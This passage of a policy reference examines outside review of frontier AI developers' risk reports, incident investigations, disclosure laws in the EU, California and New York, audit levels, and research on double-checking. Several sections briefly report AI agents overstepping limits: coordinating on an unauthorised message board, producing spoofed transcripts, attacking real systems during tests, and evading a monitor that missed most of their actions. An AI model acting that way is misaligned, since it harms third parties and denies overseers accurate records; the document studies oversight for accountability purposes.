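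Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other evidence supports this view. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors also missed nearly everything Mythos 5 did in its security-test incident.

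There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses may help someone evade it. But unlike the March redactions, which METR considered unimportant, the October omissions made the monitoring look better than it was, even to someone who read the public report carefully.

From METR's statement, such a reader can tell which way to adjust, but not how far. Anthropic could have given the same warning in its own report, without publishing the examples, by noting beside the redaction that the removed material makes the monitoring look weaker. Whoever decides on redactions has to protect confidential information, but there is an accountability gap unless someone also has to check that the remaining text gives a fair impression.

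### November: more access and more redactions

In November METR returned to automated research with much better access, including the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

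*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private reports, which gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, much as "0 of 16" had in the earlier report.

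METR also published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors for commercial reasons.

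METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see and experts might interpret differently. In March, METR saw less but could show readers nearly all of its reasoning.

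### Investigating an incident

An investigator has to find out what happened rather than wait for the developer to present an argument, as a reviewer of a risk report can. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings.

METR's investigation of that attack came out on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR worked on site at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. It reconstructed how about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorized. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Rereading the transcripts is the best way to check for many scoring faults, but it fails if the transcripts are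 false, so an investigator needs a second source, such as network logs, to compare them with.

Critics have pointed to gaps in METR's access. It reportedly couldn't use the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, which would have ruled out rerunning that model with altered evidence. When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, reruns of Mythos 5 undermined its first explanation. METR also reportedly used one of the models involved to analyse the transcripts, which risks a shared blind spot. OpenAI did supply more information twice after the initial access proved insufficient.

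METR has more time under its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic describes an initial period of eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The wider range of transcripts is especially valuable because Anthropic's first selection had left out the January incident. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic did not describe the payment or say whether it could review, redact or block the findings.

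If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they ended in November. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings, so the fullest public account of why Claude attacked real systems is Anthropic's own.

### How independent is the reviewer?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR continuous, employee-like access, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. Bank supervisors have the power of the state, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

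Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Gyges traces some of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the donors intended the money for METR.

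METR's published criticism is the best evidence against the charge that these ties make it harmless. It called one Anthropic argument inadequate in May and another "far from adequate" in October, when the company could have blocked the review. But in all four reviews from 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer who was willing to criticise the reasoning and reluctant to challenge the result. The reviews so far don't show which explanation is right. A case where METR thought the risk was high would be a much better test.

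The terms have improved since March, when METR said it wanted to limit companies' control over its publications to redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The arrangement addresses the objection about censorship better than the one about dependence, because Anthropic can still end it.

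Qualified people are also scarce. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Placing six people in each of four companies would take 24, more than two-thirds of the staff, and leave few to run tests, investigate incidents or check one another's work. If most companies use the same reviewer, they will also share its blind spots, as happened with Irregular's clients.

Better access does help with the objection that the developer chooses the evidence. A reviewer who can search the company's systems can draw a random sample of transcripts, or compare a survey summary with the original answers, without waiting for the company to select examples. METR has also produced its own evidence about safeguards. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with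 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote the risk assessment itself instead of reviewing a company's.

Access won't resolve every disagreement, though. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose evidence stays hidden.

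The firmest findings in METR's reviews concern narrow claims, such as the miscounted survey answer, where anyone with the records would reach the same result. Whether the overall risk is "low" remains a matter of judgement, even for a reviewer working inside Anthropic. A developer could make more of its case checkable by predicting, before a test, which long tasks a model will fail. METR asked for predictions of this kind in March, and an outside tester could show them to be wrong without seeing company secrets.

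## What laws and proposed standards say about who is responsible

METR can review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic has agreed to it. Lawmakers have begun to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules for developers of the most powerful models. Under all three sets of rules, if anyone is responsible for a wrong evaluation, it is the developer, and none places a duty on a contractor that supplied a faulty test.

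### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to comply, and those that don't sign it must comply by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin a year later. The Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently.

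Of the three texts, only the Code requires outside evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the part on systemic risk, defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A paid contractor can probably qualify, but one that gets most of its income from a single developer probably can't. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

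Several of the Code's requirements bear directly on scoring errors:

- Evaluation teams must get enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs that could make a model look less capable than it is.
- The developer must add a safety margin to its risk judgement, taking into account weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- Its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, must explain how each relevant test was scored and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.
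- If the developer later has reason to believe that its assessment was materially inaccurate, it must update the report.

These duties would cover many of the faults described in this report. A developer that followed them would have to look for bugs like the one that left half of HAL's runs ungraded, and correct its report if someone else found one. But the Code doesn't require anyone to recompute a score before the model goes on sale.

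Developers must also allocate responsibility for managing systemic risk. The Code has four roles and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risks themselves | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
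| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive who does not also run research or products |
| Assuring the board that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The third row is the most useful for evaluations because it separates the executive in charge of assessing risk from the executives who want to launch. OpenAI never identified who decided to release its GPT-4o update in 2025. A signatory must decide internally who is responsible for a systemic risk, although it doesn't have to publish the name. However, the Code assigns responsibility by risk, not by stage of the evaluation pipeline, so a company could have an executive for cyberattack risk, a team for the harness and a contractor for the grader, and still have nobody whose job is to compare the grader with the task instructions.

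The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. A scoring error of any size is not an incident by itself. It is debatable whether the break-ins during Irregular's tests were serious enough to count. If they were, each developer had to report them to the AI Office within five days, and Google's public silence until September would not be evidence that it failed to do so.

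### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require any minimum level of outside involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

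SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception doesn't cover that failure. A company that promises to have a second team check every dangerous-capability score, and then skips the check, therefore can't use that defence. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep promises vague. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

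Earlier versions were stricter. One would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later California Legislature analysis says that amendments removed that requirement. Amendments also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Each change made it less likely that anyone would be penalized for publishing a wrong figure.

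Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers only death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The 2026 break-ins seem to fall well short of a critical safety incident. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

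The law protects employees who raise concerns only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. At a large developer, these employees can report a problem anonymously, are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, and can expect the company's officers and directors to see the report within about three months. This is more than OpenAI's expert testers had in 2025, although a vague worry about a chatbot's tone would not qualify. An engineer at a contractor who notices a broken grader gets none of these protections, because legislators removed contractors from them during drafting, but California's general whistleblower law might still help.

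### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments bring the act closer to California's law. Both states' laws require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

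New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. California also considered compulsory audits and dropped them.

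| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Developer must disclose their involvement | No compulsory audit |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
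| False statements | Developer must update an inaccurate report; the AI Act allows fines | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Attorney general can sue |
| Error by a contractor | No separate rule; the developer answers | No separate rule; the developer may answer | No known separate rule |

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as an outside organisation using confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. The scale is meant to show readers how much an audit can establish, since a report can be called "independent" whether the auditor spent a week with a chatbot or a year inside the company.

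The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to trust much of what the company provides. AAL-2 and AAL-3 give auditors progressively broader and longer access to the company's internal information. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

Most of the errors described in this reference involved no deception. HAL's team believed its accuracy figures, and Anthropic believed that Irregular's network was closed. An auditor who accepts a company's evaluation results as a starting point can miss an honest mistake as easily as a lie. For scoring faults, having somebody recompute part of the result from transcripts therefore matters more than whether the audit reaches AAL-4. An auditor at a lower level could do this if the company handed over the transcripts.

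### An auditor inside the company

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they are checking. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what this would involve for an AI developer, partly as a way to fill the fourth role in the EU Code. They set out four choices:

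| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model and its evaluations; the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls; the company's decision-making | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees know the systems but may seem to be marking their own work; outside firms have to receive sensitive data |
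| Frequency | Yearly, quarterly, when something happens, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take time from the teams under review |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, code and models | Wider access gives better evidence but increases the harm from a leak |

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists where needed. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. They recommend yearly audits, with extra reviews after incidents or sudden gains in capability.

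Whether an audit can find anything wrong depends on what the auditors can access. An auditor could learn from a policy document that Anthropic wants transcripts read before anyone accepts a score, but only interviews and logs would show whether staff do so two days before a launch. Gomez and colleagues cite the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that the company had documented its procedures but systematically failed to follow them.

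Speed is a bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly one release in three. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. An internal auditor therefore can't check each score, but can find out whether someone does. This would be most valuable at handoffs between teams, because an auditor with access to both sides has no reason to examine only one. The auditor would be responsible for judging the company's checks fairly, while the evaluation's owners would remain responsible for any wrong score.

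### What outside evaluators get to see

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access to the model, along with appropriate information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to make this more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before:

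| Level | Access to the model | Records of the developer's own evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | Statements about the runs, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on the evaluator's data, adjust how it picks words, and see the probabilities it gives them | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
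| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They regard AL1 as the least a signatory must offer under the Code, AL2 as the current state of the art, and AL3 as experimental, since no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. In practice, developers have often offered less than AL1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

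Deeper access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions may not find the prompt that reveals the capability. Being able to retrain the model gives the evaluator a better idea of the most it can do. Charnock and colleagues add that more time and information also help evaluators avoid overstating a danger, which benefits developers too.

The third column of the table matters most for errors in the developer's own scores. At AL1, the company might tell an evaluator that its results agree with the evaluator's. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR this kind of assurance. A company can give such an assurance honestly and still be wrong if it has unknowingly accepted a faulty score. Evaluators get full transcripts only at AL3, together with access to the model's internal calculations, although the two carry very different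 risks. Reading old transcripts can reveal hazardous material, but it doesn't help anyone copy the model. Developers could reasonably offer the transcripts below AL3.

### How the industry arranges outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a report in 2025 on third-party assessments, which it treats as a complement to a company's own work. An outsider can confirm a result, test how robust it is, or bring knowledge that the company lacks. Only confirming the result would reliably expose a faulty grader, and a company that hires outsiders mainly for their expertise may never ask them to repeat a test it believes it ran properly.

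OpenAI describes its arrangements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It uses outsiders to run their own evaluations, to review OpenAI's methods, and to try out a model as experts in a field such as biology. Outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports for confidential information and factual accuracy before they publish them.

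Reviewers can assess a test's methods without access to the model. When OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to become dangerous, METR reviewed the test procedure from documents and recommended changes, as Gomez and colleagues describe. This kind of review can catch flaws in a test's design before the test produces results, but it won't catch bugs in the code.

It is sensible for the developer to review the assessor's report for accuracy before publication, since outside assessors make mistakes and the developer knows its systems best. Similarly, Anthropic's answers to METR's questions changed some of METR's views. But the assessor has no matching right to review the parts of the system card that rely on its work. If the developer reports the assessor's score without the harness or margin of error, the assessor may not find out until launch day.

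Developers can also use a review before publication to delay bad news. The Forum and OpenAI both let the developer choose what outsiders test and on what terms. The European Commission limits the developer's control over evaluators who study a model after its release. A signatory normally can't delay these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against those who follow its rules on disclosure and safety. For tests before release, the developer must send the AI Office any available outside reports, under terms that respect confidentiality and let the evaluators control what they publish.

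### A contractor's faulty grader

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The developer's published framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 50%. The model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the contractor's grader rejects 15 of the correct solutions because of their format, so the contractor reports 45%. The developer repeats the figure in its system card and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Three months later, a researcher finds the grading error. By then, no one is known to have used the model for a major attack.

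If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must answer to the AI Office. It had a duty to evaluate the model rigorously and to allow for error. A safety margin of ten points would have triggered the stronger safeguards at 40%, and the bug would have done no harm. The developer must now update its report and reassess the risk. The Commission can fine the developer if it finds that the original failure was negligent.

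The AI Office might have found the fault earlier from the transcripts in the developer's report. With 15 wrong marks in 100 runs, five random samples have this chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The AI Office may ask for more than five samples, and twenty would raise the chance to 96%. But a sample exposes the error only if someone grades the model's work again, and the Code doesn't require anyone at the AI Office or the developer to do that.

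The contractor has not signed the Code and has no obligations to the AI Office. If it qualifies as independent, its test might even satisfy the developer's duty to obtain an outside evaluation, because the Code sets requirements for evaluators' skills, security and confidentiality but no penalty for wrong results. Inside the developer, the executive in charge of risk assessments would be the natural person to answer to the board. The company's job descriptions determine whether that responsibility includes checking a contractor's grader.

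In California, the developer has published a false statement about catastrophic risk. It would argue that it reasonably believed the contractor. SB 53 doesn't define what is reasonable, so the result would probably depend on what the developer had checked. After so many public examples of faulty graders, a developer that accepted the 45% figure without reading any transcripts would have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable. A developer that had re-marked a sample and happened not to find the errors would have a much better case.

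In practice, the good-faith defence ends once the researcher has told the developer about the bug, because the developer can't then honestly repeat that the model scored 45%. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to correct a report that was wrong when published, so the developer could stop citing the score and leave the old report online. It also wouldn't have to report the bug as an incident, since the bug has injured nobody. The law wouldn't apply to the contractor unless it trains frontier models itself.

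New York's act would not apply to a release in December 2026. From January 2027, the attorney general could pursue the developer over a false statement, as in California. The 72-hour deadline would apply only if the error led to a reportable incident.

The contractor would answer mainly to the developer, under a contract that outsiders seldom see. That contract could require the contractor to test its grader on known correct answers, keep every transcript and pay for a repeat of the evaluation. Anthropic's new rules for its security-testing partners show that a developer can impose such conditions without a law. But a developer has little reason to enforce the contract if it would rather not publicise a mistake that let it launch on time.

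The contractor's other customers are in a worse position. If it used the same grader for three other developers, their models may also be more dangerous than reported. The EU Code requires each developer to update its report once it has reason to doubt the result, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the contractor, or the developer that first learned of the fault, to warn the others. Irregular did warn OpenAI about its open network, but a contractor more worried about its reputation might have waited.

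### The case for outside audit, and its costs

In the example, neither company had much reason to question the result, because the contractor wanted to deliver on time and the developer wanted to launch. An outside auditor with the transcripts would have had no stake in the 45% result and could have tried the grader on a few correct solutions. Publishing more information can't fully replace an outside audit, because some transcripts of dangerous-capability tests would be unsafe to release.

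The main drawback is delay. The Code's 20 business days are four calendar weeks, about a quarter of the average gap between major releases. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in those weeks that the evaluator ends up testing something different from what goes on sale. This is a serious objection to repeating a whole evaluation before every launch. Re-marking 50 transcripts from a completed test largely avoids this problem, because it needs no access to the model and would take a few days.

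Security concerns about outside testing are harder to dismiss. An evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards can misuse the model or leak ways to get around them, and one who works for several companies may carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this with measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and work on the developer's premises. Since they published in January 2026, models with reduced safeguards have attacked real organisations during tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. Outside testing can endanger third parties, so a duty to allow more of it should come with rules on how evaluators contain the models.

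The shortage of qualified people is the most difficult of the three problems. The Code excuses developers that search for an evaluator and can't find one. Regulators have the same trouble. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and warned that under ordinary EU hiring rules it would lose the best candidates to other employers. California's abandoned requirement might have eased the shortage by giving firms a reason in 2025 to start training auditors for the compulsory audits due in 2030.

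However, much of the checking needs no rare expertise. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary auditors already know how to examine access controls, monitoring and decision-making. These auditors could count how many runs never reached a grader, compare a survey summary with the original answers, or ask for proof that a test network was closed. Developers could reserve the few people who understand biological weapons or deceptive models for questions only they can answer.

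## What experiments show about double-checking and handovers

Proposals for outside audits and second reviews rely on another checker catching much of what the first one missed. There are few controlled experiments on this in AI evaluation, but software engineers and hospital researchers have studied similar questions for decades. They found that the benefit of a second check depends on whether the checkers tend to miss the same errors and on what the second checker knows before starting.

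### How often two checkers miss the same error

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share that gets past both is usually higher than the 1% found by multiplying the rates. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied separately written programs that fail on the same input, but the mathematics also applies to checkers who miss the same error.

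Let θ be the chance that a checker, picked at random from some pool, misses a particular error. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so θ varies from error to error. Two checkers who work separately both miss a given error with probability θ × θ, and the average over all errors is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over errors, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much θ differs between them. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance. The variance is zero if every error is equally hard to catch and positive otherwise, so two checkers from the same pool nearly always have a higher joint miss rate than that product, even if they never speak to each other.

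In the three cases below, a single checker always misses 10% of errors on average:

| How hard the errors are | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss | At least two of three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| A tenth missed 70% of the time, the rest about 3.3% | 5% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| A tenth never caught, the rest always caught | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, the 5% is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.033², and almost all of it comes from the hard tenth.

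The last column applies when checkers vote and the majority decides. Voting loses much of the benefit in the middle case because the majority can overrule a lone checker who spots a hard error. One checker misses the hard errors 70% of the time, but a majority of three misses them 78% of the time. If a single objection is enough to stop a result, three checkers miss only 3.4% of all errors, although someone must then deal with every false alarm.

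Agreement between reviewers is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Suppose a test set has 100 errors and two reviewers each find 90, with 85 found by both. Together they have found 95. An analyst who assumed that each reviewer's finds were independent of the other's would estimate the total as 90 × 90 ÷ 85 ≈ 95 and conclude that no errors remained, when there are five left. In the worst case, both reviewers find the same 90 errors, so they agree perfectly and miss ten. A benchmark owner could get a better estimate by planting known errors and counting how many both reviewers miss, provided the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

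Checkers who use different methods can do better than the formula allows, because it assumes all checkers come from one pool. Suppose one person reads a grading script and another runs it on fresh solutions. If the first always misses a tenth of the faults and the second always misses a different tenth, together they catch every fault.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and using the majority's output. The full benefit depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

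Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all had the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

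Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given how often each program failed, there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults involved students from both universities, so one university's teaching can't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the faults. Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for nearly everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

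Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the technique, and several of his former students disputed the result. They called the programming casual and the problem too small, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a partisan account with useful figures. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A group of NASA researchers that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities for independence, and also rejected it.

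The reply also shows that majority voting reduced the failure rate about 17-fold. A single program failed on about 7 tests in 10,000, and a majority vote of three failed on about 4 in 100,000. I calculate from the published failure rates that if the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about one test in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson warned engineers not to count on the larger improvement, but they did not claim that the technique was useless.

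Student programs of at most about 1,000 lines differ in many ways from an evaluation pipeline. The closest parallel in a pipeline is probably two experts who separately work out the reference answer to a test question. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but not as likely as it would be if their errors were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence. Many of the agents had mistakenly computed the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. In 121 pairs, both programs failed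 on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different agent products.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the technique. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173, so voting mostly protected against one bad program and much less against the shared mistake. Buying a second agent from another company therefore gives little protection against a misreading of the task.

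### Structured handovers between hospital doctors

A handover can lose information even if both people are good at their jobs. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a study of handovers at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors in specialist training learned to hand over patients at the end of a shift using a fixed structure called I-PASS. The outgoing doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and plans for what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

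The researchers measured errors for six months before the programme and for the same six months of the year after it, across 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Total errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. Injuries that better communication could not have prevented hardly changed. This is some evidence that the drop did not come from hospitals admitting healthier patients or getting worse at recording harm.

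The study had no control group, but the hospitals started the programme in three waves, which makes it less likely that an outside event caused the drop. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, but the doctors who classified each incident did not. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, even though their handovers had also improved. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which seems too large a change to be due to better handovers alone. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the handover structure itself contributed.

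For AI evaluations, the most promising part is having the receiver repeat the information back. An analyst who received the Generalist's results from HAL might have written, "Fifty tasks, all graded, accuracy 0.30." Someone who knew that the grader had run on only half of the attempts could have corrected the analyst, but nobody at HAL knew that. Repeating information back exposes differences between what two people believe, but not a false belief they share. If Anthropic and Irregular both thought the test network was closed, they would have confirmed this false belief to each other.

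### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation.

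In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses made primed checks for 92.5% of these and independent checks for only 1.0%, or 36 doses. An auditor who counted signatures would have found high compliance without learning that so few of the checks were independent.

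Where the policy applied, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to learn much about whether they work.

Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. They may have paid more attention because they had chosen to check. More careful nurses may also have checked more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the checks had no effect. Westbrook and colleagues observed normal work and did not assign checks at random, so they can't separate these explanations.

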